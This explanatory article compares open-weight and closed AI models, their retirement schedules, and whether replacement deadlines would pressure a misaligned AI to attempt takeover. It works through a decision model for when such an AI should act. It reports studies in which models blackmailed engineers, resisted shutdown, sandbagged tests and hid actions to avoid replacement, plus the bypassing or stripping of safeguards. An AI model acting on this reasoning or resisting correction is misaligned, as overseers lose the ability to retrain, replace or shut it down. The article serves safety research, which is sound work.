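# Open-weight releases and AI models with no retirement date

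## Open weights, served models and what retirement means

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best-known commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. The developer or a partner keeps the parameters on its own servers, and users send requests to the model there. This difference determines who can end a model's service. OpenAI will stop serving GPT-5 to developers on 11 December 2026. Meta cannot end service this way for its Llama models, because copies of them are on machines it does not control.

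Retirement dates matter to AI safety because some writers argue that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, would be in a hurry if it expected a newer model to replace it. Nobody can set a retirement date for every copy of an open-weight model. Whether that gives such a model unlimited time depends on what retirement actually ends and how long people keep using old models.

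### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a fairly short program. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text well. To answer a request, a computer loads the weights into memory and splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program passes the tokens through many rounds of multiplication and addition with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Answering requests doesn't change the weights, so the same file of weights will yield the same model next week or in ten years, provided somebody has a machine that can run it.

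Hardware is often the main obstacle to running an open-weight model. These models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). The small ones run on a laptop. But Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with more than a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a download of over 600 gigabytes, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One enthusiast ran a compressed copy on a personal computer, but it produced only half a token per second, a speed at which a 500-token answer takes about 17 minutes. Serious work with the model requires Moonshot's own service, another company's servers or a cluster of one's own. Far fewer people can therefore run a very large open-weight model than can download it.

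But publishing a model's weights lets anyone copy them and pass them on, subject to the licence. Anyone with the hardware can run the model without an internet connection, which is one reason Red Hat (2026), a software company, gives for choosing open models. The developer then cannot see or refuse any requests. Anyone can also train the model further. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba says others have made over 300,000 models from the weights of its Qwen family, which has more than 460 models. Customers have fine-tuned closed models too, but only on the developer's servers and under its terms. OpenAI, for example, shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on.

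People often call all of this "open source", which is not quite right. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) reserved that term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, takes a similar view. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone let people adopt a model without depending on its vendor, but do not give them what they need to study and modify it properly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen well-known releases against the Initiative's definition and found that none came with the required account of its training data.

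A downloaded model runs just as well whether or not its training data is public, so publishing the data makes little difference to how long the model lasts. Licences also differ. DeepSeek's models carry the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to it. Lambert notes that the courts have not tested many of these terms.

### The main families

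Meta started the current line with LLaMA in February 2023, followed by Llama 2 that July and Llama 3 in April 2024. Llama was the dominant open family until early 2025. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which showed that a downloadable model could compete on hard problems. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was out by September 2026. Alibaba's Qwen has become the most downloaded family. Its Qwen3.8 came out in two sizes, 2.4 trillion and 27 billion parameters, according to a survey of models by Build Fast with AI (2026).

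Moonshot's Kimi models are currently the strongest open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates the public weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to 4 November 2026 and, as of 3 December, gives the model an index score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model on the same index is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December. Meta has replaced the Llama name with Muse Spark Open.

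OpenAI also belongs on the list, despite its closed models. It published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. As of late November 2026, the OpenAI catalogue on endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support, listed no successor.

### How developers retire a closed model

Developers reach most closed models through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request naming a model, and the company's servers reply. Retiring a model means that the servers stop answering requests for it.

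Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets out four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has recommended a replacement and normally set a retirement date. A retired model is no longer served, and requests for it return an error. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and has lately given little more than that. It gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November. OpenAI has three stages (active, deprecated and shutdown) and gives longer notice, at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, though preview versions may get as little as two weeks.

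A model rarely disappears everywhere at once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its consumer app, on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*. Developers can still call later versions of it through the API until 14 January 2027. Cloud companies that resell Claude models, such as Amazon, may set their own retirement dates.

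### How long closed models stay in service

*Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, a forum post of August 2026, puts the median service life of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at about 1.5 years and adds that the recent pace is much faster. The table below can be used to check that figure. It lists the shutdown dates that Anthropic and OpenAI have published alongside the release dates that endoflife.date gives for their models. It covers general-purpose text models and excludes previews, the Claude 1 generation, and variants for chat, coding or research. As of 5 December 2026, twelve of the OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a fixed shutdown date still to come.

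| Developer and release date | Models | Median service life | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2023 to end of 2024 | 8 | 18 months | 12 and 25 months |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 6 | 13 months | 12 and 14 months |
| OpenAI, March 2023 to end of 2024 | 7 | 32 months | 13 and 44 months |
| OpenAI, 2025 onwards | 14 | 18 months | 12 and 21 months |

The median over all 35 models is 18 months, so the post's figure is correct, and its remark about the pace is correct for both companies. This is consistent with Anthropic's help pages, where the company tells users that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. Retirement follows some months after deprecation.

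The shorter lifespans of the 2025 models are not just an artefact of counting early. A count of this kind could mislead by including only the recent models that happened to have short lifespans, but the effect is small here because every general text model the two companies released before December 2025, except Claude Haiku 4.5, now has a shutdown date.

A bigger problem is what counts as one model. The 44 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo are how long the name was in service, and OpenAI used that name for several successive versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company shut down the March 2023 version in September 2024, after 18 months. The first version of GPT-4 was shut down in March 2026, seven months before the name was retired. The OpenAI figures are therefore somewhat too long as a measure of how long a particular set of weights stays in service, which is the relevant measure if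 the concern is a particular AI's goals. Including the variants that the table leaves out, such as GPT-5.3 Chat, which lasted about five months, would lower the figures further.

### Retirement is not deletion

Anthropic says it retires models because of the cost of serving them. Keeping a model available takes hardware and upkeep however few people use it, and the company says the burden grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. Storing a model's weights costs very little by comparison, so a developer can free up its servers without deleting the weights.

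Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) pledges to keep the weights of every publicly released model and, from then on, of every model in significant internal use "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It gives safety as one reason, because some Claude models in tests took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the announcement as going further than anything seen from other labs.

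The pledge does not cover the many intermediate versions that a company trains, tests and sets aside, unless staff put one to significant use. If the August forum post is right, those versions have the shortest working lives. The pledge also does not bind anyone who might hold the weights after Anthropic ceases to exist. Anthropic promises only to store the models, not to run them or give them to outsiders, though it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

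Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers in its app and to developers who ask. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that other models may not get the same treatment.

OpenAI makes no comparable pledge in its deprecation notices. It does tell customers there that they may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which it could hardly offer if it had erased those models. OpenAI also kept the weights of a model, mentioned in the forum post, that it stopped running after an incident involving Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

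Outsiders lose access to a retired model. The essay *AI Model History is Being Lost* uses the example of the model behind ChatGPT's 2022 launch. OpenAI may still have it in storage, but no independent researcher can run a new test on it or compare it with a current model.

### Four meanings of "no retirement date"

If a retired closed model can stay in storage indefinitely, lasting weights don't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. "No retirement date" can mean any of four things.

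It can mean that a copy exists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets this condition today, on Anthropic's word, even though Anthropic no longer serves it.

It can mean that people can get the weights, which is what an open release adds. Someone who wants Llama 2 can get it from any site that hosts it, or from an acquaintance with a copy, without Meta keeping a server running.

It can also mean that someone is running the model, which takes hardware, electricity and a reason to prefer it to newer models. Llama 2 is as capable as it was in July 2023, but a copy on a disk can't answer questions or take actions unless someone runs it. In this sense, a closed model can outlast an open-weight one. Opus 3 was retired and its weights were never published, but a company still serves it to subscribers, while an obscure open-weight model of the same age may have no users.

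Last, it can mean that the model has influence, in the sense that its outputs change what happens in the world. A model can be running and have little influence, as was probably true of the copy of Kimi K2 Thinking that generated half a token per second. Influence depends on the work people give a model, the tools and accounts they connect it to, and how it compares with the other systems around it. Some influence can continue after people stop using the model, since developers train new models on the outputs of old ones.

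Tom's Guide lists open-weight models under the heading "The models that can't be killed" because no single company can switch them off. This fairly describes the weights and people's access to them. But a misaligned AI with plans of its own would also need someone to run it and its actions to make a difference, and publishing the weights doesn't guarantee either.

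## Why replacement might put a misaligned AI under time pressure

A misaligned AI that could only get what it wanted by escaping its developers' control would have to choose when to try. Developers keep retraining their models and releasing better ones, so an AI that waits may lose its chance. The replacement clock is the time it can expect to have before that happens. If the clock is short, the AI has a reason to act while it is still weak and people can more easily stop it. Accounts of this danger often assume instead that it would hide its aims until it was almost certain to succeed.

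Millwood makes this case in a forum essay, *Can the AI afford to wait?*. The AI in the essay knows it is still in training and performs well to hide a goal its trainers would object to. Further training might change the goal anyway. The developers might also abandon the model for unrelated reasons, such as a better model coming along or the board firing the chief executive. Millwood concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from an AI that is still below human level at many tasks and has flaws like those of current language models. People would have a better chance of defeating such an AI than a more capable one.

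The argument depends on three assumptions: the AI has goals that reach beyond its present task; retraining, retirement or a stronger rival will end its chance to pursue them; and whatever comes after it will pursue something else. If all three hold, the AI has to weigh what it would lose by waiting against what it would gain.

Saying that an AI wants or expects something is shorthand here. The law professor Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such arguments assume only that a capable, goal-seeking system acts as if it had reasons and fears.

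### Goals that reach beyond the task

A model whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing if a newer model replaces it next year. The most detailed study of AIs with longer-term goals is *Scheming AIs* (2023), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. He considered a model somewhat better than humans that plans coherently and understands its own situation, trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. He put the chance that scheming would explain a substantial part of its good performance at about 25%. This is one person's rough judgement from three years ago, and it assumes a model with coherent goals.

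The goals must also reach far enough ahead. Carlsmith imagines a model whose goal is to have gold coins over the next six months but which can't escape for at least a year, so planning an escape would gain it nothing. A long horizon is also not enough if the model has little use for power. A model with the goal of making at least one paperclip can nearly satisfy it by making a dozen now, while a model with the goal of making as many as possible might give up the dozen for a tiny chance of making 10^70 after a takeover. Carlsmith compares this with human ambition. Many people could achieve more of what they want as president, but few run because running is hard and usually fails.

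In a later essay, Carlsmith finds no strong commercial case for building AIs that optimise over unlimited periods, since much of the work people want done is short, though some tasks, such as helping a company grow, might span five years. A model could also acquire long-range goals by accident, for example by learning a version of "harmlessness" that covers harm in the distant future. One reader of Millwood's essay thought it extremely unlikely that AIs would have fixed goals at all, in which case they would not rebel to protect them. If a model has no long-range goals, the prospect of replacement puts it under no time pressure, however its developer releases it.

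### Retraining, retirement and obsolescence

Retraining threatens the goals themselves, though the usual reply is that a schemer's goals would survive it. Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis* explains why. Once a model is trying to score well, for whatever reason, it is already aiming at what training rewards. Training can still improve its skills, but changing the goal behind them wouldn't raise its score. In the strongest version of this idea, the goals "crystallize" and stop changing.

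Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills can be separated so neatly. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist might try as hard as possible throughout and still end up loving bricks and indifferent to charity. Another problem, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, is that if almost any long-range goal would lead a model to behave well in training, the content of the goal doesn't affect the model's score. Training could then turn a model whose goal is paperclips into one whose goal is staples without any loss of performance.

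A model might try to prevent this by arranging its workings so that any change to its goal would hurt its score. Researchers call this gradient hacking, and Carlsmith thinks it would be hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman. According to Millwood, an AI is under time pressure if it becomes able to attempt a takeover before it can protect its goals. If it can protect its goals first, it can wait while training strengthens it.

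An AI might also tolerate small changes in goals. A paperclip-maximiser would rather be replaced by a model that wants blue paperclips than by one that wants none. But small changes can accumulate, and Millwood notes that an AI halfway through a large change may no longer mind the rest. It could then drop its plan to act before its goals drifted too far, because the goals behind that plan would have changed.

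Retirement ends a model's chance to act on its goals, whether or not those goals have changed. Millwood suggests estimating an annual "death rate" for AI projects and guesses that it would be lower than the risk from training, though harder for the AI to avoid. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shutdown dates provide part of that estimate, with a median service life of about 18 months. However, Millwood's guess is about an AI in training. Once a model is in service, its weights stay fixed, so further training can't change that version and retirement becomes the larger risk.

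As other systems improve, a model becomes obsolete and its prospects get worse, even though its weights and goals stay the same. Carlsmith describes a second-tier lab's model that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. By then it would be competing with many AIs that have different values, and it might get no share of the power.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris) defines an early schemer as a misaligned AI with no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future. In its fictional example, a model called CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at an AI lab by March 2028. CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data centre but never acts, because it judges that none is promising enough to risk getting caught. That December the lab deploys a stronger model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an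 AI takeover.

### Whether a successor would carry on

An AI loses little by being replaced if the next model wants the same things. It might even prefer to leave an escape attempt to a stronger model. Carlsmith illustrates how hard it is to secure such a successor with GPT-6, GPT-7 and GPT-8, which were hypothetical models in 2023. GPT-6 wants to make a certain data structure but can't escape, while GPT-8 will be able to. Preserving its goal through its own training doesn't help GPT-6 unless GPT-8 shares that goal. For that to happen, GPT-6 would have to influence how OpenAI trains GPT-7 while being monitored, and GPT-7 would have to do the same for GPT-8, or similar designs and training methods would have to lead all three models to want the data structure anyway.

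Redwood Research doubts that an early schemer could count on its successor sharing its goals. If many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, two misaligned models are unlikely to end up with the same one. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between generations. And a model that cares about its own welfare gains nothing from a successor that cares about its own. The early schemer could try to align its successor to itself, but the lab had just failed to align a model while working openly, and the schemer would have to work in secret with less feedback. It could also help the successor and hope for a reward, although the two can't agree terms in advance.

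An AI can come into conflict with its successor even if the successor's goal is an exact copy of its own. In an example from Salib, an AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. It builds a more capable system with the same objective, and the new system gets credit only for its own paperclips. The two then compete for the same resources, and the newer one is stronger. Salib concludes that a capable AI would have reason to put off improving itself until it knew how to align the result. With limited time before its replacement, such an AI might obstruct work on its successor, which is less ambitious than a takeover.

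Redwood Research is most sceptical that an AI's goals will carry over to its successor when those goals refer to the AI itself. It is less sceptical about goals for the state of the world, because successive models from one company share much of their data and training. If those goals do carry over, an AI can let its successor replace it and still expect them to be pursued.

### A simple model of waiting

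A little mathematics shows how the length of the clock affects the decision. Let success be worth 1 to the AI and every other outcome 0. An attempt at time t succeeds with probability p(t). The AI loses its opportunity at a hazard rate h, the chance per unit of time that the opportunity disappears, given that it has lasted so far. If h is constant, the probability that the opportunity still exists at time t is e^(−ht). The value of a plan to wait until t is therefore:

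V(t) = p(t) × e^(−ht)

The derivative of V is e^(−ht) × (p′ − hp), where p′ is the rate at which p rises. It is positive when p′/p is greater than h. The AI therefore does better by waiting as long as its chance of success grows faster, in proportional terms, than its opportunity decays. Millwood similarly suggests that an AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its odds improve.

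If the chance of success doubles every year, its growth rate is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A median life of m years corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.69/m.

| Median life of the opportunity | Hazard rate per year | Chance it survives one year | Value of waiting a year, compared with acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 0.46 | 63% | 1.26 times as much |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 50% | the same |
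| 6 months | 1.39 | 25% | half as much |

The AI does better to wait if its median life is 18 months, but to act now if it is six months. The break-even point is a median life equal to the time its odds of success take to double.

The three parts of the clock can operate at once, and if they are independent, their hazard rates add up. An AI that faced a hazard rate of 0.46 from retirement and another 0.46 from retraining would face a total of 0.92, and it would no longer be better off waiting.

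A probability can't keep doubling, so suppose instead that p doubles yearly while it is small and levels off as it approaches 1, with p′/p equal to 0.69 × (1 − p). If the median life is 18 months, waiting is the better plan until p reaches one third. An AI that starts with a 1% chance gets there after about 5.6 years, and has only about a 7% chance of keeping its opportunity that long. Waiting still raises its overall chance of success from 1% to about 2.5%, but the AI would most likely lose its opportunity before making an attempt.

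A constant hazard rate fits actual retirements badly. OpenAI and Anthropic kept each of the 35 general-purpose models in the previous section's table in service for at least 12 months, so the risk of retirement is low in the first year and rises steeply afterwards. An AI that knew its shutdown date would do best to wait until just before that date to act, as long as its odds of success were still improving.

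It is uncertain whether waiting would improve a misaligned model's odds of success. Millwood's AI gets stronger through training, the same process that may change its goals. Once a model is in service, its odds improve only if people trust it more or give it better tools and wider access. They fall as rivals and defences get stronger. If the odds fall overall, the model favours acting immediately.

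The computer scientist Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI could gain from waiting much longer. An advanced AI might spend decades gathering resources and influence while people came to depend on it for energy, finance and security. By the time it acted openly, they would be unable to resist. This argument assumes a hazard rate near zero and odds of success that rise for a very long time. The low hazard rate comes from describing the AI as functionally immortal, which might fit a system too embedded for anyone to remove but doesn't fit a model that its developer retires after 18 months. Millwood is also writing about a much weaker AI, the least capable one that could attempt a takeover at all, so the two views are compatible.

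### The cost of failure and the alternatives to an attempt

In the model so far, a failed attempt has no bad consequences for the AI, and this is the model's most serious omission. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it. Before trying, she would consider how content she is with her job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and what would happen if the police caught her. An AI considering an escape faces similar questions.

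The result changes if a failed attempt carries a penalty c, on a scale where success is worth 1. An attempt is then worth p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only when p exceeds k = c/(1 + c), and waiting is better as long as p′/(p − k) is greater than h. In the six-month case under the simple model, the AI did best to act at once even if its chance of success was only 1%. If c is 0.25, k is 0.2, so the AI should make no attempt while its chance is below 20%, and it does better to wait until the chance reaches 40%.

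How much an AI would lose from a failed attempt depends partly on how soon it will be retired. If its developer is about to retire it, it may lose only a few more weeks of service, so it has less to lose as well as less time to act. The exception is an AI whose successors share its goals, because a failed attempt would alert the developer and spoil the successors' chances too.

The AI may also have better options than an attempt. A reader of Millwood's essay argued that an agent weaker than the rest of the world combined would first try to trade, to gain legal rights or to persuade people that its aims were worthwhile. Writings in favour of its values could survive its deletion. Redwood Research has described how a trade might work, with the AI revealing that it is misaligned, ending its sabotage of safety research and reporting the security holes it knows about. In return, the company would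 donate to a foundation that would further the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept to the deal.

An early schemer has good reason to accept a deal with humans, since it is unlikely to win by force and expects stronger models to make it obsolete. Humans also have an advantage over a later AI as trading partners because they already exist. The main obstacle is trust, since the AI isn't a legal person and can't sue the company for breaking the agreement. Still, if people could make a credible offer, time pressure might lead a misaligned AI to confess instead of attacking. Without such an offer, it might turn to quiet sabotage. Redwood Research mentions writing insecure software that a later AI could exploit, though this helps the early schemer only if the later AI is willing to further its goals.

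An AI capable of a takeover might not make these calculations well. Some of Millwood's readers expected that a few early systems would break out too soon and others would wait too long, whatever the odds. Another reader thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of success would be fairly rational.

### Experiments with threatened replacement

Researchers have tested whether current models act to avoid replacement. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which placed models in fictional workplaces and gave them a chance to harm their employer. In one scenario, the model was doing other work when it found company emails describing a plan to replace it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

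*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises two further results on what causes misaligned actions. The threat of replacement was enough by itself, but so was a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction, which led models to leak confidential documents.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated why the company's models had behaved this way. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They believe Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in fiction might do. In a similar test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

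The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour by training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. This lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, worked equally well. If training on advice about other people's problems can remove most of the behaviour, the behaviour is unlikely to be a deliberate response to a deadline. But suppressing blackmail doesn't make a model safe in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

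### Do models favour themselves over a successor?

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scored slightly higher on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in service and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were identical both times, so a consistent judge would give the same answer in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model argued for keeping itself in the first role and for installing itself in the second.

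Most models did this in more than 40% of cases. The open-weight models in the main comparison ranged from 27.5% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 76.9% for Mistral-Nemo, with Llama 3.1 8B at 66.2%, gpt-oss-120b at 51.5% and DeepSeek-R1 at 49.4%. The closed models varied even more, from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, so whether a model is open or closed is a poor guide to how it will behave here. A low score doesn't always reflect good judgement. In a separate comparison using published benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any other model, including weaker ones.

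In one variation, Migliarini and colleagues tested whether a like-minded successor matters by telling two versions of Qwen3-30B that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one. The rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% in the standard version and from 33.2% to 16.7% in the reasoning version. The second drop is less certain because the reasoning version's results already varied by about 15 points between runs. Both drops are in the direction the argument predicts, although a fine-tuned successor needn't have the same goals. Telling the models to accept replacement lowered the rates much more, to 32.1% and 3.2%.

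### What models do when they have tools

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang and colleagues measured models' actions. They gave 15 models simulated tools and put them through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands the model a decision about itself. The model might have to shut down, report its own mistake or pass its work to a replacement. The researchers used other AI models to judge the behaviour and fixed rules to check the record of tool use. Models resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes where a model resisted, the step that the person needed never happened.

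The researchers then changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When the model faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it resisted and blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The share in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited its task stayed at 12%. Telling the model that a better successor was already licensed, rather than that nothing else came close to it, made no significant difference.

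In another comparison, models deliberately gave wrong answers on a short knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights, compared with 5% when the score had no consequences. This behavior comes close to an attempt to delay replacement.

Five of the 15 models have open weights, and all five ranked between third and eighth in how often they resisted. Zhang and colleagues also had written reasoning from three of these five in some episodes.

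| Open-weight model | Episodes with reasoning | Resisted | Reasoning mentioned its own survival | Reasoning called the episode a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 230 | 34% | 50% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 231 | 29% | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 | 48% | 74% | 98% |

The clearest evidence of concern about deletion comes from gpt-oss-120b. It mentioned its own survival in only 4% of episodes when the threat was a restriction, compared with 45% to 67% in every other condition. In 35 of the 79 episodes where it resisted, its reasoning was mainly about survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Kimi K3 usually wrote about the users who depended on it. Qwen3.8-27B often planned to hide its actions, but it kept referring to the goal in its instructions and may have been playing a role. Most of Qwen's episodes also came from a single scenario.

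Some of the resistance was unrelated to the model's own future. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) likewise found that giving a model a long-term goal increased covert misbehaviour more than anything else they varied, while pressure such as threatened replacement often affected its reasoning without changing its actions.

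### How far the results carry over

All of these scenarios are artificial and designed to tempt the model, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models resist replacement in ordinary use. Comparisons between matched scenarios are more informative. If changing "deletion" to "restriction" halves the rate at which models block an outcome, the threat to the model affects what it does, at least in similar scenarios. Zhang and colleagues caution that the 12 basic scenarios behind this result all follow the same storyline.

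Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the samples where it described the situation as real and in 6.5% of those where it described the situation as an evaluation. Yet Kimi K3 called nearly every *SurvAIval* episode a test and still resisted in 29% of them. Suspicion can't explain all the differences in behavior, and its effect seems to vary from model to model.

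Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the case for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Uuk and colleagues think such grounds may be impossible to get for the most dangerous behaviours, because a sufficiently realistic test would be irresponsible to run.

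The experiments also show whether a model resists replacement when an opportunity arises, but not whether it would pass up a poor chance now for a better one later, which is the choice at the centre of the waiting argument. A direct test of time pressure would offer that choice and vary the risk that the later chance never comes.

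## What can still end an open-weight model

An open-weight model can still disappear, even though no one can shut down every copy at once. Its publisher can delete the files, a government can forbid companies to use them, and the firms that serve the model can drop it. The software and machines that run it also age. A popular small model will probably survive all of this, but an obscure or very large one may not.

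### Two closed models that disappeared in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

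The order against Anthropic was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order was a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence. The law is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, because it isn't clear that a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The letter worked anyway because one company controlled access to the models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described a continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models whenever it saw fit.

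The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight family, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. A similar letter to Moonshot could not have switched off the copies of a Kimi model that people had already downloaded.

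Moonshot also could not have repaired those copies. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and applied it to every Fable 5 user. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But someone who holds a model's weights can decline such a fix or remove the safeguards that came with the model. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from the newest model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

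### Removed weights and the copies that replaced them

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and that they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for customers, had also begun serving it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI told readers they could still try the model in its playground under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

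In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained links to sexual abuse images of children. David Thiel, who wrote the report, later called for the withdrawal of models that could still produce such images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had long been public when its publisher, Runway, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

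People had downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before its removal, more than any other image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article's writers had been asking Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. They welcomed the removal but noted that Civitai, another site for sharing image models, still offered the model and hundreds of its derivatives.

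A copy was on Hugging Face again by 7 September, nine days after the deletion. The account that holds it, *SD v1.5 community*, has one member, and its stated interest is "legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". The copy's listing shows 2.36 million downloads. The company DeepInfra also sells access to the model, so people can use it without downloading anything.

The deletion did break programs and tutorials that pointed to Runway's page, and some users didn't know where else to look. One of them, aki0327, took the error for a licensing problem and asked for permission to download the model. Another user replied with the address of the copy. Such a deletion probably discourages casual users, but it has little effect on anyone willing to search for a few minutes.

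The same thing has since happened to Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1, which came from a different company, Stability AI. A base version of 2.1 was still on Hugging Face in June 2025, when the security company Protect AI scanned it. The official pages later began returning errors. A user midway through a project that depended on the model asked whether Stability AI had retracted it. Nobody in the discussion knew, but a volunteer posted a script to download four unofficial copies from the family, totalling about 101 gigabytes. Microsoft lists its own copy of 2.1 in its cloud catalogue.

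Volunteers can also save models in bulk. In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove models made to generate images of real people. Hundreds of its users organised on the chat service Discord to find the models and upload them to Hugging Face, and some shared software that automated the work in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes the result. Many of these models were small derivatives, and most people would think Civitai was right to remove them. The case shows that a model can survive objections if enough people want it.

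### What a licence change can stop

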